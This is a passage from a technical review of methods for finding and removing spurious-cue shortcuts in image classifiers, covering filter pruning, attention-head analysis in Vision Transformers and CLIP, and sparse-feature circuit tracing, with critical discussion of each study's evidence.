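The table gives accuracy on test images in which the cue is unrelated to the label. In BiasedMNIST, each digit usually has its own background colour. In Corrupted-CIFAR10, each class of small photographs usually has its own type of corruption, such as fog. In CelebA, the cue is again gender. The BiasedMNIST network has four convolutional layers, and the other two datasets use a ResNet-18.

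| Dataset | Cue agrees with label (training) | Original network | Subnetwork | Subnetwork after fine-tuning | Parameters removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | varies by class | 76.5% | 89.7% | 91.8% | 67.6% |
| BiasedMNIST | 99% | 88.9% | 96.1% | 98.1% | 20.9% |
| BiasedMNIST | 99.5% | 75.1% | 92.2% | 96.3% | 29.9% |
| BiasedMNIST | 99.7% | 66.1% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 35.0% |
| BiasedMNIST | 99.9% | 10.0% | 15.7% | 60.5% | 85.6% |
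| Corrupted-CIFAR10 | 95% | 47.2% | 55.4% | 57.2% | 82.3% |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10 | 98% | 33.4% | 42.8% | 50.5% | 89.6% |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10 | 99% | 26.9% | 23.1% | 42.4% | 92.2% |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10 | 99.5% | 22.0% | 21.9% | 34.2% | 77.8% |

On CelebA, the subnetwork gained 13 points without any changes to its weights. Some of the core information was already in the network, and removing filters let the final classifier use it.

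BISE fails when the exceptions become too rare. At 99.9 percent on BiasedMNIST, only about 60 of the 60,000 training images have an unexpected colour, and the original network does no better than random guessing. The subnetwork reaches 15.7 percent accuracy. FFW, an earlier method that searches for such subnetworks with the help of an unbiased dataset, reaches only 19.9 percent, so the network may not contain a good one. On Corrupted-CIFAR10, BISE makes no difference at 99.5 percent and lowers the average accuracy at 99 percent, where the three runs vary widely (a standard deviation of 11.4 points). Fine-tuning helps in all of these cases, but it changes the weights, so its gains do not show that a good subnetwork was already there.

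De Moura Matos and colleagues chose the masks for CelebA and BiasedMNIST by their accuracy on unbiased validation images, which an auditor may not have. Using the last mask of each run instead made little difference on CelebA, where accuracy was 90.1 percent. On BiasedMNIST at 99.7 percent, it lowered accuracy from 90.8 to 88.3 percent.

BISE was also compared with simpler ways of removing filters, on BiasedMNIST at 99 percent. Removing filters at random made accuracy fall quickly. Removing the filters with the smallest weights made it fall more slowly, but it never exceeded the original network's accuracy. Removing the filters with the lowest BISE gate values raised accuracy for a range of network sizes around the one BISE had chosen. The improvement therefore comes from the choice of filters and not from the smaller network.

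Most of the improvement came from the reweighted loss. Reweighting alone gave 96.0 percent accuracy, and adding the auxiliary head's penalty gave 96.1 percent. The penalty alone gave 91.1 percent, slightly less than the 91.9 percent from training the gates with neither. The penalty, which is the part of BISE that targets the cue directly, therefore had almost no effect on accuracy on this dataset.

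### What the removed filters show

BISE searches for a subnetwork that classifies well on reweighted images, so it may remove a filter for reasons unrelated to the cue. The removed filters are therefore not necessarily the shortcut circuit. On CelebA, BISE removes two thirds of the ResNet-18's parameters, which probably did not all serve to recognise gender.

Suppose a network has two channels that detect waterbirds equally well, one that detects water, and one that responds to camera noise. A mask that keeps only one of the bird channels works well, whichever one it keeps. It removes the other bird channel, the noise channel, and the water channel, but only the water channel carries the shortcut.

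Chance is likely to affect which of the filters that hardly matter are removed, because every gate starts exactly at the threshold between open and closed, and a slight push in either direction determines whether its filter is kept. Across runs on CelebA, the share of removed parameters varied by less than one percentage point, but masks of the same size can remove different filters. *Certified Circuits* (2026) seeks formal guarantees of a circuit's stability.

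The subnetwork BISE extracts still carries much of the colour cue, though it is harder to read. De Moura Matos and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict the background colour from the activations just before the last layer. The classifiers were right 97.6 percent of the time on the original BiasedMNIST network and 82.1 percent of the time on the subnetwork, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The subnetwork's gain in accuracy could come from a weaker colour signal or from a better balance between colour and shape at the last layer.

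To use a mask as evidence about a circuit, one would put the removed filters back in small groups and measure the cue's effect on paired images. Only the filters that restore the shortcut when put back belong to its circuit.

BISE also requires a label for the cue in every training image. When these labels are missing, De Moura Matos and colleagues train a second network for one epoch and use its predictions instead, assuming that a network learns the easy cue first. With these predicted labels, the subnetwork reached 87.5 percent on CelebA, averaged over the three best runs. On BiasedMNIST, the predicted labels closely matched the true colours and the results hardly changed. The assumption fits bright background colours well, but the labels would be misleading for a cue that the network learns late.

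BISE is less effective when the data contain several shortcut cues at once. On digits with one colour on the left and another on the right, each correlated with the digit, it raised the accuracy of a small fully connected network only from 58.2 to 60.3 percent. On images where neither colour was the one correlated with the digit, accuracy rose from 5.2 to 7.7 percent.

### Masks without labels for the cue

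PruSC, the method in *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024), needs no cue labels. It sorts the training images into eight clusters by their activations in the network's penultimate layer. On CelebA, these clusters matched gender (97.3 percent) about as closely as hair colour (97.0 percent), although the network was trained without gender labels. A blond person in a cluster of mostly dark-haired people is therefore probably an exception to the correlation between hair colour and gender.

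PruSC gathers these exceptions into a class-balanced subset of about 10 percent of the training data and uses it to learn a mask. The loss rewards correct classification and adds a small penalty for every weight kept. It also pulls together images of the same class from different clusters and pushes apart images in the same cluster, so that images no longer group by shared background or gender. PruSC then fine-tunes the remaining weights on the same subset.

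The table shows worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-50. The two pruning methods remove about half of the weights. DCWP is an earlier pruning method that treats the examples the network misclassifies as the exceptions.

| Method | CelebA | ISIC | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 49.7% | 34.4% | 74.9% |
| DCWP | 73.2% | 45.1% | 66.4% |
| Last layer retrained on PruSC's subset | 67.7% | 48.8% | 75.5% |
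| PruSC | 89.7% | 75.1% | 82.5% |

DCWP needs enough mistakes to learn from, but the fully trained network made hardly any on its training images, so DCWP had to collect them from earlier stages of training. PruSC works on the finished network. Retraining the last layer on the same subset of images achieved far less than PruSC, so the images alone do not explain the gain. But fine-tuning also contributes, and the table does not separate its effect from the mask's.

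PruSC's mask is also less convenient than BISE's for locating a circuit. It removes individual weights, so a filter may keep only half of its weights and respond to something new. The mask identifies connections, but a person can no longer inspect the remaining filters as if they were the original network's.

### Pruning before anyone has seen the cue

PruSC needs training images that contain the cue, but someone who downloads a trained network may have only a few hundred images, none with the cue. Suppose a network learned to recognise horses partly by a copyright tag. On photographs without the tag, its predictions are right and its heatmaps highlight the horse, so the user approves them and never learns about the tag.

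Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, addressed this case. They weaken every unit that the approved images rarely activate. A unit's contribution to an explanation is its activity, times its weight into the next layer, times the influence of the unit it feeds. The method chooses new weights that keep these contributions close to the old ones on approved images, with a penalty on the effect that each unit would have if it did become active. Under a simplifying assumption of independence, the solution is:

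new output of a unit = old output × A / (A + λ)

A is the unit's average squared activity on the approved images, and λ sets the strength of the pruning. With λ = 1, a horse detector with A = 4 keeps 80 percent of its output, and a tag detector with A = 0.01 keeps 1 percent. This does not help when a unit responds to both horses and tags, so a second version applies the same rule to the principal components of a layer's activations. The user chooses the strongest pruning that lowers validation accuracy by at most about 5 percent.

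Linhardt and colleagues refined the networks on up to 700 approved images per class and then pasted the cue onto every test image. On ISIC, where the cue was again the coloured patch, the second version was the only method to raise a VGG-16's accuracy on images with the cue by more than 10 points, though the patch still had some effect. Retraining the whole network on the clean images, which lacked the cue, left this accuracy virtually unchanged.

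The second version was the most robust method in two of three comparisons on a ResNet-50 misled by a watermark on pictures of cartons. No method improved on the original VGG-16, which associated a grey frame with mountain bikes. The frame had little effect to begin with, and pruning somewhat reduced accuracy on clean images.

The form of the cue also affects which version works. In experiments on handwritten digits, a small corner mark changed the activity of few units, and pruning single units removed its influence. Blur, a colour shift or a missing lower half changed the activity of more units, and the single-unit version lost accuracy. The version based on principal components worked for all four cues.

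When the cue is unknown, the method weakens whatever the approved images did not activate, including core features missing from those images. It does not identify the cue or locate its circuit. A user can compare the network before and after pruning, as Linhardt and colleagues did on CelebA. Shirt collars counted against a prediction of blond hair in the original network, but much less after pruning. The pruned network recognized more of the blond men and blond people wearing neckties, but fewer of the blond people in hats and in blurry pictures, where the hair is hard to see and weaker cues had helped.

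The method suits shortcuts such as stamps, tags and frames that are missing from the user's images. It is unlikely to help with backgrounds, because every photograph has one. If the approved waterbird images show water, they activate the water channels, and the method preserves those channels along with the bird detectors.

### VGG-style networks and ResNets

For VGG-style networks, the evidence comes from Linhardt and colleagues. They found a gain for one VGG-16 and none for another, and their CelebA result used a network built on VGG-16 blocks. They did not extract a circuit in any of these experiments. The BiasedMNIST network is also a plain stack of convolutions, but it has only 240 filters, so success there is little evidence that the same method would work on a VGG-16. The experiments on photographs for BISE and PruSC used only ResNets. Olah and colleagues found similar curve detectors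 in a VGG19 and a ResNet, but called the evidence anecdotal and did not trace a circuit in either.

Masks should be easier to interpret in a VGG network than in a ResNet-18, because closing a gate in a VGG network switches off exactly one filter's output. In the ResNet-18, BISE uses 3,840 gates, two per channel in each block. One gate follows the block's first convolution, and the other follows the addition at the skip connection. Closing the second gate erases everything that earlier blocks had added to the channel, regardless of which block detected the cue, and later blocks can write into the channel again.

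## Finding attention heads that respond to a spurious cue

In a Vision Transformer, attention heads are the easiest units to inspect, because each one produces a map of where it gets its information. What a head adds to the class token is a weighted average of value vectors, which it computes from each token's activations:

head output = sum over all tokens of (attention weight × value vector)

A head with a high attention weight on a watermark takes information from that spot, but we cannot tell from the weight what the information is or whether later layers use it to choose a class. A head can therefore attend to a cue without affecting the prediction. A recent study of chest X-rays leaves open whether this happened in its case.

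### A head that attends to text on X-rays

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, ran 200 chest X-rays through a ViT-B/16 that had learned from ImageNet photographs, not X-rays. The X-rays came from a public COVID-19 collection and carried hospital labels, patient identifiers and other text. For each of the network's 144 heads, the researchers measured how the class token's attention was distributed over the 196 patches:

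- Entropy is −Σ a log a, where a is the weight on each patch. It is 5.28 when all the weights are equal and falls as attention concentrates on fewer patches.
- Mean attention distance is a weighted average of distances in the image, which separates heads that stay local from heads that reach across the picture.
- Peak attention is the largest weight on any one patch.

In the first six layers, the average entropy was between 5.0 and 5.2, close to an even spread. Only three heads in the network had an entropy below 3.0.

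| Head | Entropy | Mean distance | Peak attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 10 (L8H10) | 2.88 | 6.18 | 0.346 |
| Layer 9, head 3 (L9H3) | 2.91 | 2.28 | 0.090 |
| Layer 7, head 2 (L7H2) | 2.97 | 2.00 | 0.094 |

L8H10's peak of 0.346 comes from the first X-ray that Muhumuza and Kalenzi examined, which had "D CLINO" stamped in the top left corner. No other head had a peak above 0.124. If attention were spread evenly, each patch would receive 1/196, or about 0.005, so the stamped patch received 68 times as much.

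For each X-ray, they then divided L8H10's average attention to the nine patches in the top left corner by its average attention to the 36 central patches, which stood in for the lungs. They counted an image as affected if this ratio was above 2, which was true of 123 of the 200 images (62 percent). The mean ratio was 57.5 in the affected images and 0.77 in the others.

The ratios make the effect look larger than it is. In affected images, the corner patches had an average weight of 0.0164, so the nine together received about 15 percent of the head's attention. That is more than the 5 percent they would get from an even spread, but far less than the 34.6 percent that a single patch received in the first image. The sharp difference between the two groups (p < 0.0001) is expected, because the ratio determined which images counted as affected.

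### Erasing the text

To find out what attracted the head, Muhumuza and Kalenzi first covered the corner with a grey square of average brightness. Attention to the lungs rose from 0.0026 to 0.0202 per patch, but attention to the corner rose too, because the square contrasted with the tissue around it. They then inpainted the corner with a continuation of the surrounding texture. Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose 1.52-fold on average in the affected images and hardly changed (0.99-fold) in the others.

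The corner's content therefore does draw the head's attention, though perhaps because of its high contrast and not because it is text. The affected images had more contrast in the corner than the others but not more edges, and a blank square also drew the head's attention. The shift towards the lungs is also modest. If lung attention starts at 0.0026, a 1.52-fold rise takes it to 0.0040, still less than an even spread of attention would give. Most importantly, the inpainting test measured only attention, and the network was not making diagnoses, so the test could not show that the text affected one.

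### Other networks and further training

Muhumuza and Kalenzi repeated the search in two other transformers and tested L8H10 on a second set of X-rays, NIH ChestX-ray14.

| Network | X-rays | Head | Images affected | Mean ratio, affected | Mean ratio, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | COVID-19 | L8H10 | 62% | 57.5 | 0.77 |
| ViT-B/16 | NIH | L8H10 | 79% | 34.9 | 0.92 |
| DeiT-Base | COVID-19 | L9H2 | 88% | 11.8 | 1.11 |
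| ViT-Large/16 | COVID-19 | L8H8 | 80% | 16.2 | 0.53 |

The NIH result is the most direct replication because it uses the same head on new images. In the other two networks, the researchers searched all the heads again and reported the one that stood out. A larger network has more heads to choose from, so the rate for a typical head would be a useful comparison.

They also fine-tuned the ViT-B/16 on 200 X-rays. When they trained only the last two layers and the classifier, 122 of the 123 affected images remained affected. This was expected, since changes to layers 11 and 12 can't affect the attention of a head in layer 8. The mean ratio still moved from 35.6 to 34.8, so something other than the training must have differed between the measurements.

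Training all twelve layers was a better test. Of the 123 affected images, 121 stayed affected, and the mean ratio fell to 29.2. The total rose from 123 to 125. Muhumuza and Kalenzi take this as a sign that fine-tuning may entrench the behaviour, but a difference of two images is too small to support that. The head also had little opportunity to change, because the training set was small and the learning rate was low, and lower still for earlier layers.

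### Removing the head

If a classifier uses the text through L8H10, removing the head should change its predictions mostly on affected images. Muhumuza and Kalenzi tested this in two classifiers that others had fine-tuned on chest X-rays, one that chooses among five diagnoses and one that detects pneumonia. In the first, they also removed L8H10 together with L7H2 and L9H3.

| Classifier | Heads set to zero | Predictions changed, affected images | Predictions changed, other images | p |
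|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five diagnoses | L8H10 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| Five diagnoses | L8H10, L7H2, L9H3 | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |
| Pneumonia | L8H10 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.435 |

Removing the heads changed predictions on affected images no more than on others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that the inpainting test had already proved that the signal was real, so the network must encode it redundantly, with other heads supplying it when a few are removed. They conclude that the network contains an annotation-reading circuit that output-level evaluation cannot detect.

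A simpler explanation is that L8H10 attends to the text but the classifiers do not use it. The head already attended to corners in a network that had never been trained on X-rays, so it cannot have learned to do so from the link between hospital stamps and disease. ImageNet photographs contain text and high-contrast detail, and a head that responds to them would also respond to a stamp. During fine-tuning, later layers might learn to use that response or to ignore it.

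The ablation results fit this explanation at least as well, but they are weak evidence for either. In the five-diagnosis classifier, removing L8H10 changed the predictions for six affected images and four others, too few to rule out a small difference. The three-head test was also not very thorough, because L7H2 and L9H3 were included for their concentrated attention, and their low peaks and short distances give little reason to think they respond to the stamp. Zeroing any three heads might have caused the same rise in changed predictions, from 5 to about 10 percent.

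### Attending to a cue and using it

Studies of other transformers show that a head's attention pattern can be a poor guide to its effect on the output. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studied a transformer for tabular data and found two heads in its first layer with almost equally concentrated attention, but only one had a large effect when removed. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews a translation experiment in which Voita and colleagues removed each of 48 heads in turn. Some heads with clear attention patterns were dispensable, while some with patterns that were hard to interpret were critical.

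*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), by contrast, found heads in a language model that both attended to a cue and influenced the prediction. The cue was actors' names, planted in film reviews to indicate whether the review was positive. These heads pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review, and switching them off reduced its reliance on the shortcut.

Attention heads can also be redundant. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined models that answer questions about images. Removing a group of 21 heads from Qwen-VL 7B changed some of its answers, but 85.5 percent of those answers did not change when the researchers removed any one of the heads alone. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3 percent. Removing one head still lowered the score margin of the original answer by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so removing a redundant head can change the scores without changing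 the answer. In the X-ray classifier, removing L8H10 shifted confidence by only about 0.01 on average.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, developed a way to find backup heads. It removes the known heads first and then scores every other head u:

score of u = effect of removing u once the known heads are gone − effect of removing u from the intact network

A backup head scores high because it matters only after the known heads are removed. Gong and colleagues tested this on a known circuit in the language model GPT-2-small that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Removing the three heads that mainly supply "Mary" reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads took over. The new score ranked a backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time,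 compared with 67 percent for the best score computed on the intact network alone. Scoring the other 143 heads of a ViT-B/16 after removing L8H10 would take 288 runs per image.

The method assumes that the network produces some behaviour for the backups to preserve, which in GPT-2-small is predicting the correct name. But nobody has shown that the stamp affects the X-ray classifiers' diagnoses.

### The experiment that would decide

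Muhumuza and Kalenzi measured how removing heads changes predictions, but not how removing the stamped text changes them. The quickest way to test this would be to inpaint the text in the same 200 X-rays, run the edited images through the two fine-tuned classifiers and compare the disease scores before and after. This test also evaluates the network's output, so the claim that output-level evaluation cannot detect the circuit is premature.

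A fuller version would control what the classifier learns. Muhumuza and Kalenzi propose fine-tuning on two X-ray sets of equal size, one with consistent annotations and one with the text removed. To settle the matter, the stamps in the first set should agree with the diagnosis, and the comparison should cover disease scores as well as attention. Each test X-ray would need a partner that differs only in its stamp. One could then patch L8H10, and later larger groups of heads, with their values from the partner image:

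| Effect of changing the stamp | Effect of patching L8H10 | Effect of patching a larger group of heads | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease score stays the same | – | – | The classifier does not use the text |
| Disease score changes | Reproduces most of the change | – | L8H10 carries the shortcut |
| Disease score changes | Reproduces little of it | Reproduces most of it | Several heads carry the shortcut |
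| Disease score changes | Reproduces little of it | Reproduces little of it | The shortcut takes another route |

If the stamp affects only the classifier trained on informative stamps, fine-tuning created the shortcut, even if L8H10 attended to corners from the start.

### Measuring what heads contribute in CLIP

CLIP makes it easier to see how a head affects the output. It turns an image into a vector, turns a caption such as "a photo of a landbird" into another, and picks the class whose caption is most similar to the image. The image vector is built from the class token's residual stream, which is a sum, so each head has its own share of every class score. Leaving out a normalisation step:

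score for a class = sum over heads of (head output · caption vector) + the same for the MLPs + a constant

This is a head's direct contribution. It leaves out any influence the head has through later layers.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) introduced this approach in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. They found that nearly all the direct contributions came from the last four attention layers. Replacing the contributions of all the MLPs with their averages reduced ImageNet accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. For each head in those four layers, they then searched 3,498 short descriptions for the ones that best explained the variation in its output. One head's descriptions were about places, such as "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", and another's were about letters of the alphabet.

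They used these descriptions to select the location heads by hand and replaced those heads' contributions with averages. The table gives CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without any training on that dataset. For comparison, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times and reported the best result.

| Heads removed | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
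| Ten random heads (best of five trials) | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

In ViT-L/14, accuracy rose from 47.7 to 72.9 percent for landbirds on water and from 66.2 to 77.8 percent for waterbirds on land, while it changed by about a point or less for the two majority groups. This pattern would be expected if the heads carried the background shortcut. In ViT-H/14, accuracy rose 17 points for landbirds on water but fell 7.5 points for waterbirds on water, so part of the effect may have been a general shift towards the landbird label.

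Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, extended the method to networks without a text encoder by learning linear maps from each component's output into CLIP's space. They removed the ten components most associated with location but not with birds. Worst-group accuracy on a cleaned version of Waterbirds rose from 73.3 to 81.5 percent for DeiT and from 80.0 to 91.1 percent for DINO. They also found that networks trained on ImageNet spread useful features over many layers. CLIP's accuracy collapsed when they ablated the last few layers, whereas DeiT's and DINO's reached zero only after they ablated more than half. This makes redundancy in the X-ray networks more plausible, but removing ten components was enough to weaken the shortcut in DeiT.

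### Background heads that do not cause the mistake

A head that represents the background may not be the one that links it to a class. To separate the two, *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) took the groups of images where the background and bird don't match and recorded which head contributed most to each prediction. Heads that contributed most more often on misclassified images than on correct ones were candidates for the background shortcut, and heads with the opposite pattern were candidates for recognising the bird.

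In ViT-B/16, Yeo and colleagues' main shortcut candidate was head 10 in layer 10. When CLIP classified the background instead of the bird, the head that contributed most was a different one, which they label head 16 in layer 11. Removing the heads that represented the background impaired CLIP's ability to name the background much more than removing the shortcut candidates did. They conclude that the shortcut heads encode the association between background and bird rather than the background itself. For gender and occupation, however, the same heads encoded both the association and the cue itself.

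| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Shortcut heads removed | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
| Bird heads strengthened | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| Both | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Both, on random heads | 36.9% | 15.2% | 43.1% |

To strengthen the bird heads, the researchers amplified the parts of their output that matched descriptions of the two kinds of bird. This helped more than removing the shortcut heads. In ViT-L/14, removing just one shortcut head raised worst-group accuracy by 7 points, so a single head can visibly affect the output.

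### Heads that read text in images

CLIP misclassifies some images because of words written on them, as Rajaram and colleagues found with traffic lights. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced this error to heads in the second half of five CLIP networks. They added words to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and calculated how much of each head's attention to the patches fell on the words. They then went through the heads from the highest score down, testing each one:

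1. Switch the head off, along with those already chosen, so that it no longer writes to the class token.
2. If accuracy on images with misleading text does not improve, skip the head.
3. If accuracy on ordinary images has fallen by a point or more, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the head to the circuit and continue, stopping after ten skips in a row.

In step 2, a head that attends to text joins the circuit only if removing it improves the predictions, a distinction the X-ray study did not make. The circuits contained at most 10.1 percent of each network's heads. Removing these heads raised accuracy on ImageNet photographs with misleading words by 17 to 22 percentage points and changed accuracy on the original photographs by less than a point.

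Hufe and colleagues also varied how much attention the chosen heads gave the patches, without removing the heads. The less attention the heads gave the patches, the less the written word influenced the prediction. In the smallest network, the head with the highest score attended more to the patches when the image contained text. It also responded to some ordinary ImageNet photographs, which turned out to contain watermarks or copyright tags.

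Attention scores still ignore what a head takes from the text. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, scored each patch by its effect on a particular direction in the head's output:

score of a patch = attention weight × (patch's value along the direction − head's output along the direction)

Suppose a head gives a stamped patch a weight of 0.35. If that patch has a value of 2 along the direction and every other patch has 0, the head's output is 0.7 and the stamp scores 0.35 × (2 − 0.7) = 0.455. If the stamp also has a value of 0, it scores 0, however much attention it gets. The score measures only what the head writes, so testing whether the network uses it requires an intervention.

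*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, used sparse features of each head's output as the directions. It redirected the chosen heads' attention from the patches to the class token and compared the results with Dyslexify's, averaged over five CLIP networks. RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT are image datasets in which misleading words accompany the objects.

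| Method | Ordinary ImageNet images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |

Choosing heads by their outputs gave better results on all three sets, though by less than a point on PAINT. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the scoring rule, because the methods also differ in how they search for heads and what data they use.

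The closest parallel to the X-ray study is Hufe and colleagues' test on WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP that diagnoses skin lesions. Adding misleading labels to the photographs lowered its accuracy by up to 22.1 points, and removing the text-reading heads recovered up to 19.3. But CLIP is trained to match images to captions, which encourages it to read text in images. Training a classifier on diagnoses encourages it to use a hospital stamp only if the stamp helps predict the diagnosis in the training data.

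## Tracing circuits of features and connections in Vision Transformers

An attention head can move information about a cue between tokens, but other units have to turn that information into a class score. For example, freight cars in ImageNet often carry graffiti. A Vision Transformer that relies on the graffiti has to detect it, combine it with features such as wheels and containers, and use the result to raise the "freight car" score. Three recent methods try to trace these steps through the whole network. The residual replacement model connects sparse features in neighbouring layers, cross-layer transcoders expose connections between features in their learned weights, and Vi-CD prunes the connections between heads and MLPs.

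### Connecting sparse features layer by layer

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced the residual replacement model in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of each layer in three networks: a ViT-B/16 trained on labels, CLIP, and DINOv2, a successor to DINO that also learns without labels. Each autoencoder compares the activation vector x with a large set of features, keeps the k highest scores, and rebuilds the vector from those:

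z = the k largest entries of W_enc (x − b), with all others set to zero
rebuilt x = W_dec z + b

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, z holds the features' activations, and b is a learned offset. Kim and colleagues used only autoencoders that explained more than 85 percent of the variance.

To interpret a feature, people looked at the image patches that activate it most. In a blind comparison, the researchers and 16 non-specialists found features easier to interpret than neurons in every layer. The researchers then labelled 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in total. Features in the first layers respond to colours or lines within a single patch, and those in later layers respond to object parts and whole objects. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret. One feature responded to watermarks, a typical shortcut cue.

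In the circuit, a node is either a feature's activity, averaged over all tokens, or a layer's error term, the part of x that its autoencoder misses. The score of the connection from feature u to feature d in the next layer is:

importance(u → d) = (change in m per unit of d) × (change in d per unit of u) × (u − u′)

Here m is the class's score minus the average score of all classes, and u′ is the median activity of u over the dataset. The first two factors are gradients, so the formula estimates how much m would fall if u dropped to its median and only d passed on the effect. This is attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching. For example, a graffiti feature might have an activity of 3 and a median of 0. If it raises the freight car feature by 0.4 per unit, and the freight car feature raises m by 2 per unit, the connection's score is 2 × 0.4 × 3 = 2.4.

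The method then builds the circuit backwards:

1. In the last layer, keep the k features with the largest effect on m.
2. In the layer before, add up each feature's connection scores to the features already kept, and keep the k features with the highest totals.
3. Repeat step 2 until the first layer.

Gradients in Vision Transformers are noisy, partly because of the attention and normalisation steps. Kim and colleagues therefore extended LibraGrad, an existing correction that removes some gradient paths and rescales others, to cover sparse features. They also summed over tokens before computing the gradients, which made the calculation about 200 times faster, so it takes a few seconds per image.

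### Why features gave more faithful circuits than neurons

Kim and colleagues measured faithfulness on 1,500 ImageNet images. They averaged it over circuits of many sizes, from empty to containing every feature, so even random circuits score 25 to 30 percent. For comparison, they also adapted the cross-layer attribution method of Rajaram and colleagues to sparse features.

| Units | How the circuit was chosen | ViT trained on labels | DINOv2 | CLIP |
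|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | At random | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| Neurons | Backward selection | 26.3% | 26.7% | 30.2% |
| Neurons | Backward selection, corrected gradients | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Features | At random | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Features | Cross-layer attribution | 56.3% | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| Features | Backward selection | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Features | Backward selection, corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

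Cross-layer attribution probably did worse because it ignores the class score. But it did slightly better on a third measure, which tests how much ablating a circuit's nodes weakens the circuit's later nodes.

The gap between features and neurons has two likely causes. First, the neurons in this comparison appear to be the individual coordinates of the residual stream. Heads and MLPs can write to the residual stream in any direction, so there is no reason for graffiti to line up with one coordinate. Its signal is spread over many coordinates that also carry other information, and a small circuit of coordinates captures little of it. Second, ablation sets a feature to its median, which is zero for a feature that is inactive on most images, so ablating it changes nothing on a typical image. A feature circuit can therefore leave out thousands of features with little effect, whereas almost every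 coordinate is active on every image.

In language models, the neurons inside the MLPs did about as well as autoencoder features, so this result does not show that neurons are poor units in general. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because an MLP applies its nonlinear step to each of these neurons separately, which encourages features to line up with them. Kim and colleagues do not report the same test for a Vision Transformer. The ranking method also matters, since correcting the gradients more than doubled the faithfulness of the neuron circuits in the ViT trained on labels.

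Faithful feature circuits can also contain parts that nobody can interpret. For example, the circuit for "Granny Smith" runs from green colour through round fruit to a feature specific to that apple, but the error term seems to play a large role between two pairs of layers.

### Removing one feature per class

To test the method on shortcuts, Kim and colleagues chose seven ImageNet classes in which Neuhaus and colleagues had found a spurious cue. For each class, they traced the circuit of one image containing the cue, with k = 3, and a person picked out the node that represented the cue. In the image of a freight car, the last-layer feature for "freight car" drew on features for graffiti, containers and wheels. The cues in the other classes were a bird feeder for hummingbirds, eucalyptus for koalas, a water jet for fireboats, a label for hard discs, houses and a river for gondolas, and a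 tennis court or player for rackets.

They then ablated the chosen feature and tested the network on the cue-only photographs used for SpuFix, scoring it the same way, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Telling real images from cue-only photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original ViT | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| One feature removed per class | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 0.848 | 0.917 |

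Kim and colleagues call SpuFix an upper bound because it uses all the training images of a class, though another method could in principle do better. Removing one feature, chosen from one image, achieved 79 percent of SpuFix's gain. The features therefore respond to the cue in other images too, and the network uses them.

The result is weaker evidence about the circuits. All seven features are in layer 9, one step before the last layer in the circuit, and the experiment didn't test any of the connections. Ranking the features of layer 9 by their effect on the class score might have found the same seven. The experiment also didn't compare the results with those of removing a random feature from the same layer.

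Damage to the seven classes can barely change overall accuracy, because they make up only 350 of the 50,000 validation images. A drop of 0.001 corresponds to about 50 images. If all 50 were in these classes, accuracy on the classes would have fallen by about 14 points. Accuracy on each class, with and without the cue, would show whether the network still recognises a clean freight car.

### Reading connections from a transcoder's weights

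The circuits in Kim and colleagues' method start from individual images. Finding out how a network usually connects two features would mean repeating the calculation over a large dataset. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng avoid this by using a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates an MLP. It converts the MLP's input into a few active features and uses them to predict the MLP's output. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature also helps to predict the outputs of MLPs in later layers:

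predicted output of MLP l = sum over layers l′ up to l of (decoder from l′ to l × active features of layer l′)

Once training is over, the weights are the same for every image. A feature s affects a later feature t if the vectors that s writes point in the direction that t reads:

w(s → t) = (sum of the vectors s writes to the layers between s and t) · (vector t reads with)

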